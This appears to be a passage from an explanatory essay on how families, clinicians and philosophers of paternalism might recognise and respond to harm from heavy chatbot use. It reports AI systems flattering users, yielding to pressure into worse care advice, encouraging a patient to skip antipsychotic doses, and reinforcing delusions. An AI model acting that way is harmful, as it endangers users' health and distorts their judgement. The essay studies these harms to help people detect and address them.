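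These interviews covered small groups, so they can't show how common such secrecy is. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In 4.1% of them, the poster had a human partner who knew about the AI, and in 0.7% the poster was hiding it from a partner. Most posters were single or didn't mention a partner, and people who hide an AI companion may be reluctant to post about it even there.

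Relatives can also have interests of their own, which a brief online form can't reveal. Ruth's sister might want her free in the evenings to sit with their mother. A father might discover that his daughter has been asking a chatbot how to leave the family's religion, and sincerely call her chatbot use an addiction. Someone in a custody dispute would benefit if the court thought the other parent was out of touch with reality.

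Family and friends may also no longer be close enough to notice harm. A participant in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) said that because of Replika they no longer saw much need for a circle of friends. Withdrawal is among the clearest warning signs, but it also leaves fewer people to notice the others. The Gallup survey suggests that most young users do have a close friend, but keeping that friend informed is harder. Brooks told Dupré that the chatbot has often divided people in a delusional spiral from the people in their lives.

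Worried relatives may also ask their own assistant, which may be as agreeable as the user's. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases in which someone seeks advice on behalf of a child, a pet or an elderly parent. In the cases that a model had answered appropriately when the question was neutral, they had a simulated caregiver ask for a worse option and press for it in up to five messages.

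Across models, the advice became inappropriate in a larger share of cases after this request than in an equally long neutral conversation, by 10 to 51 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first reply, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth. In the conversations about elderly parents, the models often failed to ask what the parent wanted. Another AI model judged the replies, but two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations and also found more bad advice when the caregiver pressed for the worse option.

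These were medical decisions, so the rates could be quite different for a family argument about a chatbot. Still, Ruth's sister could tell an assistant that Ruth is delusional, propose cancelling her broadband, and get a sympathetic plan for doing it from an assistant that had heard only one side. As in the experiments on quarrels, this support could leave her less willing to make up. Ruth's own assistant could also be agreeing with Ruth about her sister.

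### How many alarms would be right?

Even a fairly perceptive family will raise many false alarms if serious harm is rare. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 100,000 users are harmed. Relatives notice 60% of these cases, and they wrongly suspect harm in 2% of the other users:

- Correct alarms: 100 × 60% = 60
- False alarms: 99,900 × 2% = 1,998
- Share of alarms that are correct: 60 ÷ (60 + 1,998) ≈ 3%

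About 97% of the worried families would be wrong, even though only one in fifty families of unharmed users would worry. Another 40 people would be harmed without anyone noticing.

All of these numbers are invented. The rate of harm is plausible for severe cases, since Dupré reports an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of a manic or psychotic crisis. It could be much higher for milder harms, and the result depends heavily on this rate.

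| Users harmed, out of 100,000 | Share noticed | Share of other users wrongly suspected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 2% | 23% |

Teaching families which signs to ignore, such as the bare fact that someone talks to an AI, would help more than teaching them to be more watchful. If families noticed 90% of harmed users instead of 60%, 30 more in every 100 would have someone worrying about them, but the average alarm would be hardly more reliable. If more watchful families also became quicker to suspect harm in users who are fine, alarms could become less reliable than before.

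The last row, where harm is ten times as common, could describe people who already show concrete signs of trouble, such as having stopped sleeping or missed weeks of work. David's worry about Michael belongs here, because David had seen code that didn't run and heard a claim to have overturned physics. A relative's worry based only on a vague dislike of the chatbot belongs in the first row.

An alarm that is right 3% of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance that a particular user is harmed from 0.1% to about 3%. That is enough reason for Ruth's sister to ask her to dinner and find out how she is, but not enough to tell her that she is ill. If their mother then starts worrying because the sister told her to, her worry adds no evidence, just as the assistant's repeated praise added none to the case for the formula. The same arithmetic would apply to an alert that a company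 sent to a contact chosen by the user.

### Talking to someone who sees no problem

Arguing with the user often fails. In CU Anschutz's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, a clinician warns that telling people in a psychotic state that they are wrong and should snap out of it will push them further away. Contradicting healthy people doesn't do much either. Vazire's essay for the National Humanities Center reports that small doses of feedback have had little effect on how people see themselves.

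The psychologist Xavier Amador developed a different method, LEAP, for the families of people with serious mental illness who don't believe that they are ill. The name stands for Listen, Empathize, Agree, Partner. Amador (2023), in *I am Not Sick, I Don't Need Help!*, sets out the steps with sample phrases, and Ruth's sister could adapt them like this:

1. She listens, then repeats what Ruth has told her and asks if she has understood it. "You've worked on this every night since March and nobody will take it seriously. Is that right?" She doesn't correct anything, play it down or leave out the awkward parts.
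2. She empathises with the feelings, including those that come from a belief she thinks is false. Amador's example is a man who is afraid of hidden cameras. A relative can tell him that anyone would be scared without agreeing that the cameras exist. The sister can say that it must have hurt when the physics teacher laughed.
3. She looks for things they agree on and gives up trying to get Ruth to admit that she has a problem. They might agree that Ruth is exhausted, or that an expert ought to see the formula.
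4. She offers to work with Ruth on one of these. They could write to an astronomer together, or work out what the formula predicts for Neptune.

Ruth will probably ask what her sister thinks of the formula. Amador advises the sister to promise an answer later and ask to hear more first. When she does answer, she should apologise because her view may disappoint Ruth, admit that she could be wrong, and say that she hopes they can disagree without a fight. Amador also recommends apologising for earlier behaviour that felt disrespectful.

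This approach is awkwardly similar to the assistant's, since both the sister and the assistant respond warmly to Ruth and avoid contradicting her. People in the experiments on flattery often took even neutral replies as approval, so if the sister only listens, Ruth may conclude that her sister now agrees with her. The sister's promise to give an answer guards against this, provided she keeps it. In *Helping Someone with MI Accept Treatment*, Amador explains the method to relatives and advises them to respect the person's experience without agreeing that it is real.

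LEAP also assumes that the relative is right. Its purpose is to get someone to accept treatment, and Amador tells relatives in his slides to express empathy "strategically". A user who knows what she wants could reasonably find that manipulative. Still, if most alarms are false, it is sensible to start by listening at length. The sister may learn that Ruth had wanted to leave the choir for years, in which case the sister should change her mind.

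The evidence for the method is thin. A recent pilot study, *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness*, taught LEAP to 14 carers in a nine-week course that also covered other skills. It compared the families before and after the course, so it couldn't separate the effect of LEAP from the effects of the other training or the passage of time.

Timing may matter as much as technique. Brisson and Brooks told Dupré that their group has had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Its moderators also find scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual ones, because some can be proved wrong. This is mildly encouraging for Ruth, whose formula makes predictions. But Brooks hears from people who insist they were never delusional as often as from people who have recovered.

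### Training for relatives

Addiction services have long worked with families of people who refuse help, and researchers have tested their methods far more thoroughly. The best-studied method is Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), in which a therapist works with a family member without the drinker or drug user present. *'Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support'* lists three aims: to improve the family member's own life, to support the drinker or drug user's sober activities and to encourage that person to seek help.

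The relative learns to identify what triggers the drinking, what the drinker gets from it and what harm it does. They stop doing things that unintentionally make drinking easier, and they try to make sober time more rewarding. They also prepare for moments when the drinker might accept help. Ruth's sister might stop ringing at seven to get her up after a late night, and start driving her to choir on Thursdays and taking her to dinner afterwards. She would suggest seeing a doctor on a morning when Ruth was complaining of tiredness.

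In an early trial described in *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*, 64% of relatives who used an approach that avoided confrontation got the drinker into treatment, after an average of four to five sessions. Significantly fewer succeeded with counselling to join Al-Anon, a support group for drinkers' families, or with the Johnson intervention, in which family and friends confront the drinker together.

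*Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry*, a review of 14 studies with 691 relatives, found the training (CRAFT) twice as effective as the alternatives at getting drinkers and drug users into treatment. Between 77% and 86% entered treatment when their relatives had both individual and group sessions, but only 13% to 40% did when their relatives worked through a book alone.

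A more recent trial in ordinary clinics had less impressive results. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, randomly assigned 18 Danish alcohol treatment centres to offer relatives six individual sessions, six group sessions or just a self-help book. After three months, 29% of the relatives who had sessions said the drinker had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those who had the book. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible effects of sessions ranged from slightly lower odds of entering treatment to more than six times the odds. Only 60% of relatives answered the follow-up. If none of the drinkers whose relatives didn't answer entered treatment, the rate across all three groups was about 15%.

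The trial compared CRAFT with a weaker form of CRAFT, so it isn't evidence that the method fails. Most previous studies had offered 12 to 14 sessions. But the trial suggests that families shouldn't expect the early trial's 64% from a short course at a local clinic.

Gambling is probably a closer comparison with chatbot use than alcohol, because no drug is involved and people can easily do it alone on a phone. All five gambling studies in the review had low rates, between 12.5% and 23%. Gambling itself may not explain the low rates, because the review also links success to how well therapists were trained and whether the programme included treatment for the gambler or drinker.

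Studies have found that CRAFT also improves relatives' own mental health and relationships, which matters for people like the mother in Dupré's article, who sat at the top of the stairs at night while her son screamed in the basement. The Human Line Project gives families a separate channel because hearing people describe their delusions in detail can upset relatives. In the Danish trial, Hellum and colleagues asked every relative about violence and threats at the first interview. The sessions covered early signs of domestic violence and a safety plan, because a drinker may react badly when the family starts behaving differently.

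Relatives could join that trial only if they saw the drinker regularly or wanted to again, so the method is of little use to a user whose family has given up. Success also means that someone enters treatment, and there is no standard treatment for believing in a formula. Ruth's sister would have to choose another goal, such as getting her back to choir, which would count as a success only if Ruth were better off there.

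## How can a clinician find a harm that the patient does not report?

A doctor who sees Ruth about her tiredness may never hear of the assistant, because many patients don't mention using AI. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 428 (82.5%) said they had not told their physician.

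The researchers warn that this is not the share of patients who conceal their AI use from a doctor. They didn't check that a visit had taken place, and 144 of the 519 said they had at some point skipped one because the AI suggested they didn't need it, so some may have had no doctor to tell.

Respondents who answered "no" could give several reasons. Most feared a negative reaction from the physician (87.9%) or didn't want to undermine the physician's authority (72.7%). Fewer said that the physician hadn't asked (30.4%) or that they hadn't thought it important (29.2%). Ruth would probably give the last reason, since she doesn't know that her evenings have anything to do with her health.

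*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a US survey in which 63.3% of the 12- to 21-year-olds who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. The survey didn't ask specifically whether they had told a doctor. But these users were more likely than their peers to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some of them probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and didn't.

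Many patients will answer if someone asks about their chatbot use. Over six months, a German hospital clinic asked new psychotherapy patients whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and 245 of the 812 who answered (30.1%) said they had (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*). They generally rated the experience well. But when the clinic asked about personal crises, 121 of 197 users said they had turned to a chatbot in one, and 82 of those 121 said it hadn't helped. The clinic would have missed this if it had asked only a general question about usefulness.

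In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), the researchers Saba and Weeks recommend asking patients what they have found helpful about a chatbot, then whether anything was unhelpful or problematic. Starting with the benefits should reassure patients who expect a scolding. But it won't be enough for a patient who sincerely believes the chatbot has only helped.

### The patient who trusted Noah

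Sometimes the first sign of trouble is a treatment that doesn't work. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. A first-episode psychosis clinic prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone, but after six weeks he had improved only a little. His parents reported that he was increasingly secretive and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot.

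The parents could see that the patient spent hours with the chatbot and was secretive about it, but they didn't know what it was writing. A peer-support worker, whose job typically involves drawing on personal experience of mental illness, won the patient's trust and found out. The patient called the chatbot Noah and described it as "the only person that understands me". When he raised concerns about his medication, Noah had repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

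Skipped doses would help explain why the drug had seemed not to work. Without the peer-support worker, the clinic might have concluded that his illness was resistant to treatment. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas add that he could have missed doses for other reasons, such as a lack of insight into his illness.

With the agreement of the patient and his parents, the team replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection. The team asked him about his relationship with Noah and told him they were worried that its advice had put his health at risk. Like the LEAP method for relatives, this didn't require him to admit that he was wrong. They avoided debating whether Noah was right, since a debate would have set them against the one "person" he felt understood him. They drew this approach partly from the treatment of delusions that two people share. In four weekly sessions, they also explained that chatbots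 are language models that tend to flatter users and can reinforce unsafe beliefs without anyone intending it.

He and the team then wrote a safety plan. He would delete his chat history, use the chatbot only for brief supervised tasks with its memory turned off, and rely mainly on an in-person social anxiety group. The team presented the injection as a way to avoid daily decisions about his medication.

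Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions, went to more groups and used the chatbot less. He said he was disappointed in Noah for "misleading" him, so he eventually reported the harm himself. But the team had changed several things at once, and his condition closely followed how consistently he took the injections. The medication could account for much of the recovery, including his new opinion of Noah.

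Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest that clinicians ask about hours of daily use, secrecy about the conversations and reliance on a chatbot for emotional support. They think these questions matter most when a young person who spends a lot of time online doesn't respond to treatment. Ruth might not seem secretive, because she is proud of her formula. And many people who spend hours with a chatbot and rely on it for emotional support may be no worse off.

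### What a chat log adds

Even a frank patient can only summarize months of conversation. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, read the chat logs of Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and had lost a lot of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she began to wonder if he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

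When Ms. A arrived at the hospital, she believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. The logs showed how the belief about her brother developed. She had pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and reassured her that she wasn't crazy.

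A psychiatrist who only interviewed Ms. A might have concluded that the chatbot had given her the idea. Another might have assumed that ChatGPT was only part of the content of her delusion, as television is when a patient thinks the newsreader is addressing them. The logs contradict both accounts. They also contain warnings that Ms. A might not have remembered or thought worth repeating.

She recovered in hospital within a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, now upgraded to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after more lost sleep, her delusions returned, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that ChatGPT's role in her illness was more coincidental than causal, but they think it clearly helped her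 delusions form the first time.

One of these psychiatrists, Karthik Sarma, describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis in an article from UCSF (2026). Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make a susceptible person ill sooner or more severely. A clinician can use a chat log to check whether strange ideas appeared before or after the long conversations, but can't tell from it what would have happened without them.

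A patient's account may be incomplete. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, partly on a chatbot's advice, and he later gave the doctors a transcript. In the transcript, ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic and described him as "expanding" when he asked about mania.

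The transcript contained no request for such support. He could have made one in another chat that the doctors never saw, but they think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. Most users never see a second model's answer, but after he recovered, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

Clinicians need consent from patients to read their AI conversations, and consent to read one doesn't cover the rest. The logs may also contain private facts about friends and relatives who haven't consented, and a patient on a locked ward may feel unable to refuse. Kahlon and colleagues discuss a gentler approach, in which the clinician invites patients to bring prompts and replies to an appointment. The clinician then sees only what the patient chooses to share.

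Contented users may be the most willing to share their chats. Ruth might happily bring forty pages about the planets because she thinks they document a discovery, whereas someone who has been skipping medication has a reason to keep the chats private. A team that wants to read a log also has to ask before the patient deletes it. Deleting the chat history was part of the plan for Noah's user.

Few clinicians have time to read logs. UCSF and Stanford planned a study for 2026 that would compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records. Sarma hopes it will identify signs of an approaching crisis.

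### Questions for an ordinary appointment

Most doctors will have to rely on conversation. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions in five areas: AI use, why the patient uses it, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. The last column of this table shows how Ruth might answer if she were exhausted but blamed her job.

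| Area | Sample question | Answer that calls for follow-up | What Ruth might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which AI tools do you use, and how often? | Long daily sessions, or support from AI alone | One assistant, most evenings |
| Why | What needs does AI meet that nothing else does? | Mainly reassurance, or company in place of people | It takes her theory seriously |
| Attachment | What is it like when you can't use it? | Distress, or emotional dependence | She would miss it but would manage |
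| Reality and risk | Has AI responded to your beliefs differently from other people? | AI supports a fixed belief that others doubt, or has influenced decisions about treatment or safety | A physics teacher laughed, but the assistant sees that it's a breakthrough |
| Effect on functioning | Has using AI changed your sleep? | Lost sleep, withdrawal from people, problems at work | No, she is tired because of work |

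The question about beliefs works well for Ruth because she can answer it without doubting her formula. She only has to report that the teacher and the assistant disagreed, which gives a doctor good reason to ask more.

The question about sleep works badly because it asks Ruth for the cause, and she wrongly blames work. A doctor can instead ask separately when she goes to bed, what she does in the two hours before that, when this began and when she last went to choir. The doctor can then point out that the late nights and the conversations began in the same month, and suggest that she put the assistant away at eleven for two weeks to see how she feels. Her answer afterwards could still reflect what she hoped or expected, but it would be better evidence than her current guess.

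These plain questions can also help the doctor tell the four versions of Ruth apart, which her usage and her rating could not do. A Ruth who has noticed nothing will say that she is fine, then mention that she goes to bed at two and hasn't sung since spring. A Ruth who knows what she loses by spending her evenings this way will say so, and will add that she wants them anyway. If Ruth sleeps well and sees her friends at weekends, the doctor may find nothing to treat. An interview cannot settle whether anyone may overrule the Ruth who accepts her losses, because that is a moral question.

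Nobody has yet validated the framework. Hudon and colleagues built it from their reading of the research and intend it mainly for teaching. They say it isn't a screening tool and can't predict risk. They also say that a patient who uses ChatGPT to summarise lecture notes doesn't need the whole interview. A worrying answer about suicide or delusions should lead to the usual psychiatric assessment. They tell clinicians to ask about benefits too, and not to assume that preferring AI to people is a sign of illness.

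They want clinicians to write down more than "uses ChatGPT", which is of little use to a colleague reading the file later. Their model note describes a patient who uses ChatGPT for an hour or two a day for emotional support and feels understood by it, but reports no change in important beliefs or treatment decisions. It also lists better coping with anxiety as a benefit.

### What medical records count

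In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm by searching for words related to AI in the clinical notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and read their notes. In 28 cases, they judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse.

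An earlier Danish study searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both, and identified 38 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes these patients as "only the tip of the iceberg".

| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark Region |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 215,712 | 53,974 |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| What the researchers counted | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Chatbot use that may have worsened any mental illness |
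| Cases | 28 | 38, including 11 with delusions |
| Share of patients | 0.013% | 0.07% (0.02% for delusions) |

The Danish rate is about five times as high, mainly because the researchers counted more kinds of harm, such as self-harm and chatbots helping patients restrict their eating. The two rates for delusions alone are fairly close, given how few cases there were.

Like a company's count of complaints, these rates don't show how often harm occurs. A case is counted only if the patient sees a clinician, the chatbot comes up, the clinician writes it down, and the note contains a word the researchers searched for. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 of a hospital's patients, clinicians ask one patient in ten about chatbots, and they record half of what they learn. Even if every patient answers fully, the records will contain 50 cases. If clinicians start asking everyone, the records will contain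 500, although the number of patients harmed hasn't changed.

Danish clinicians did not systematically ask about chatbots, and the notes of only 126 patients (0.2%) mentioned one. At the German clinic, which did ask, 30.1% of patients had used one for their mental health. Part of this gap may arise because the German patients were seeking psychotherapy and answered later, when chatbots were more popular. But a more than hundredfold difference suggests that Danish clinicians did not record most of their patients' chatbot use.

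Mentions of harmful use became more common in the Danish records over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks part of this increase came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also says the study does not establish that chatbots caused the harm.

Greater awareness can also produce false positives. A clinician who has just read about "AI psychosis" may blame a chatbot that a patient merely happened to use. The Vanderbilt researchers who sorted the cases agreed with each other 86.1% of the time, which leaves some doubt about a total as small as 28 cases.

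Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because clinicians ask new patients more about recent months than they ask long-term patients. A first psychotic episode is not necessarily a patient's first contact with services. Twenty-four of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, so some may have had a clinician who could have asked about chatbots earlier.

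In 18 of the 28 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. In only three cases, it seemed to have set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The researchers based these judgements on clinicians' notes, without chat logs like those that made Ms. A's case harder to interpret, and they call for future studies to include logs.

Bergson and colleagues say their rate fits with OpenAI's estimates, such as the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because their rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years.

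Surveys of clinicians produce much larger numbers. The American Psychological Association (APA) found that 36% of psychologists had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But these are percentages of psychologists, and the percentages of patients could be much lower. If 100 psychologists had 50 patients each, and 15 of them each had one patient who was developing distorted thinking or delusions, the rate among patients would be 0.3%.

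The Vanderbilt study's design meant it could not have counted Ruth. She has no diagnosis of psychosis, and a clinician would probably write "fatigue" in a note about her.

### People who never see a clinician

Clinicians can't question users who never make an appointment. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who have "spiritual awakening" experiences with chatbots that can be deeply destabilising but that nobody recognises as mental illness. Users who feel enlightened have little reason to see a psychiatrist. Users and relatives reported mostly serious cases to the Human Line Project, yet they mentioned a hospital admission in only about a fifth of them. No study has measured how many affected users see any clinician, but probably only a minority do, since milder harms such as lost sleep and fewer friends seldom seem like medical problems.

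Relatives can sometimes alert a clinician to a harm that a patient in their care does not report. United States privacy law "in no way prevents" clinicians from listening to relatives and using what they learn in the patient's care, as the federal Department of Health and Human Services explains in *What options do family members of an adult patient with mental illness*. The law is much stricter about what clinicians may tell relatives. If an adult patient who is able to make the decision objects, a clinician may share information with the family only when the clinician sees a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety that the family could help to reduce.

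A clinician can also promise to keep what a relative tells them confidential. If the patient later asks for the file, the clinician may withhold any of that information that would probably reveal who provided it.

Ruth's sister could therefore ring the doctor and describe the late nights, the formula and the missed choir practices. The doctor would hear only the sister's side, and couldn't tell her what Ruth said in reply. If the doctor suddenly asked Ruth about planets, it would be obvious who had called. But the doctor could ask how Ruth spends her evenings, which any tired patient might expect, and Ruth would probably be delighted to explain.

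## When is it right to act against what the user prefers?

Suppose the doctor has talked to Ruth, and her sister has explained why she is worried. Ruth has listened to both and now knows what they know, but she would still rather keep her evenings as they are. Her sister can drop the subject, keep arguing, or do something Ruth has refused, such as cancelling her broadband.

Of these, only cancelling the broadband for Ruth's own good would be paternalism, since she can ignore an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts lying as interference, so it would also be paternalism if her sister falsely told her that the company was about to close her account.

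### Hard and soft paternalism

The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not apply to that person. Mill thinks the strongest argument is that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly, because people confuse what is bad for others with what they themselves dislike.

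Mill thinks friends may press advice on someone who doesn't want it, and he wishes they would tell people their faults more often, but he leaves the final decision to the adult being advised.

This argument applies to some of Ruth's beliefs better than others. She probably knows best whether she is lonely, but she has no special knowledge of how her assistant treats a worthless idea. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that an argument from what people usually know can support only a presumption against interfering, with exceptions wherever they know less. He finds a second argument in Mill that would protect Ruth even when she is wrong, which is that choosing for oneself is valuable whether or not the choice is wise.

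Mill allows anyone to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly. Someone nine hours into a conversation with an AI about a breakthrough might be in such a state, but a novelist close to finishing a book might be too.

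In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) turns this exception into a general principle. Soft paternalism permits interference with a person's dangerous choice only when the choice is substantially less than voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with fully voluntary choices. Feinberg imagines a man who agrees to something dangerous while drunk and badly informed. A soft paternalist may stop the deal that night, but if the man agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, only a hard paternalist may still stop it.

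Feinberg defends the soft view because he thinks a person's life belongs to that person. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, replies that any right may be overridden if the consequences of upholding it are bad enough. He imagines someone in a tall building who shoots a man already falling past the window to his death. The shot violates the man's right not to be killed, but shortens his life by only a second or two. Similarly, a seat-belt law can infringe a person's right to run their own life only slightly, while the stakes for that person's own good are enormous. Arneson calls it fanaticism to insist on the right in such a case.

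If Ruth knows what she is losing, then on the soft view her sister has only to stay in touch and keep making her case. On Arneson's view, her sister would have to weigh how much good interfering would do against how much of Ruth's control over her life it would take away. Cancelling the broadband does badly on both counts, because Ruth could still get online with her phone and would be furious at the interference.

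### What makes a choice less than voluntary?

Feinberg says that a perfectly voluntary choice requires a person who is competent, free of coercion and subtle manipulation, aware of everything relevant, and not tired, agitated, depressed, drunk, in pain, hurried or acting under a compulsion. Hardly anyone has ever met this standard, which would rule out even taking an aspirin for a headache, since the person is in pain. He therefore requires a choice to be more voluntary the more dangerous it is. For example, a man who spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry is acting on a false belief, but nobody needs to stop him.

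A false belief makes a choice less voluntary only if the choice depends on it. Feinberg borrows Aristotle's distinction between acting in ignorance and acting because of ignorance. If Ruth enjoys the formula as a puzzle, she would spend the same evenings on it even knowing it was worthless. If she stays up because she expects to change astronomy, she is acting because of her ignorance, and that choice is less voluntary. But many people knowingly attempt things that are unlikely to succeed. Feinberg notes that if being wrong about the outcome were enough to make a choice involuntary, every losing bet would have been involuntary from the start, and nobody could tell until the race was over.

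Ruth may also not know that her assistant agrees with everything she says. In that case she is mistaken about her evidence, and the remedy is to tell her. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without limiting anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. It is less certain that users want to know about flattery, since some would rather not think about it, just as people at a magic show don't want to hear how the trick works.

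Telling Ruth may not be enough, either. Dworkin admits that he often leaves his seat belt undone, although he knows the risk "in some intellectual sense", because he doesn't really feel it. If failing to feel a known risk made choices involuntary, soft paternalists could overrule nearly everyone. It would be fairer to show Ruth how the assistant behaves, for example by letting her watch it praise three formulas she has invented. If she understands what she has seen and goes back to her evenings anyway, her sister can no longer attribute the choice to ignorance of how the assistant works.

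Compulsion looks like the easiest case. Dworkin describes a smoker who knows the facts and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. He sees no theoretical problem with forcing the smoker to stop, because that wouldn't impose anyone else's values on him. Feinberg is more cautious. He thinks neurotic compulsion makes an act less voluntary, but that some weak-willed acts are fully voluntary even though they go against the person's own standards. Most people who say they ought to spend less time on their phones are probably weak-willed in this way. The number of hours they spend doesn't distinguish them from people who can't stop. Several serious but failed attempts to quit would be better evidence of compulsion.

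Lost insight seems to justify the most interference. In psychiatry, insight is a person's awareness that their beliefs or experiences may be symptoms of illness. Someone without it may refuse treatment because of a belief the illness caused, like the young man whose chatbot, Noah, agreed that his medication was poison. But Feinberg stresses that many people with a mental illness can still reason well and make their own decisions. A man who is wrong about coded messages on the internet can still be capable of deciding where to live. Doctors and relatives can also misjudge a user's insight, and the user will find it especially hard to correct them because disagreeing looks like further evidence that insight is missing.

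### Preferences that fit the circumstances

A preference can be suspect even if the person is well informed, healthy and under no compulsion. For example, a widower who has had no visitors for two years might say he prefers his AI companion to people. He may mean it, but he may have come to prefer the companion because it is the only company he can get.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, through a process they don't notice. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did. To apply this distinction to the widower, we would need to know whether he lost interest in people before or after they stopped calling.

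Martha Nussbaum thinks the history isn't enough, because people often adjust their desires sensibly, as children do when they stop wanting to fly like birds. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum considers their contentment a problem because they lacked things on her list of what every human life needs. Friendship and affection are also on that list, so the widower's contentment wouldn't reassure her.

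A list like that can make outsiders overconfident. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that people who accept bad conditions can't think for themselves. Many are choosing the best option available to them. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be protecting her position in a household she can't afford to leave. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that they would probably give up if conditions improved and they had a chance to reflect.

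Khader's account is the most useful in the widower's case because it suggests what to do. Someone could visit him every week and, after a few months, ask what he would like. If he still prefers the companion, there is less reason to think he had merely adapted to his circumstances. Taking the companion away first would leave him in the conditions that made his preference suspect, with less company than before.

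In Elster's fable, the grapes were out of reach before the fox formed any opinion of them. AI companions also complicate this picture, because a companion that always listens can make friends who are willing to visit seem like hard work. A user's preference for the companion may therefore adapt to the product as well as to loneliness.

### Three tests of an endorsement

When a user endorses a relationship that others think harmful, there are three obvious ways to check whether the endorsement is sound. We could ask whether the user would still endorse the relationship if fully informed, whether they would still endorse it after trying alternatives, and whether they would later regret it. Any of these tests can lead us to accept an unsound endorsement or reject a sound one.

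| Test | A distorted preference can pass | A sound preference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | An addict knows every fact about the drug and still craves it | A novelist would lose heart if she knew how few people would read her book |
| Trying alternatives | A lonely man gives up his companion for two weeks, sees nobody and goes back to it | A violin student takes a fortnight off and never practises again |
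| Later regret | An inventor believes in a worthless invention until he dies | An investor takes a fair risk, loses and wishes she hadn't |

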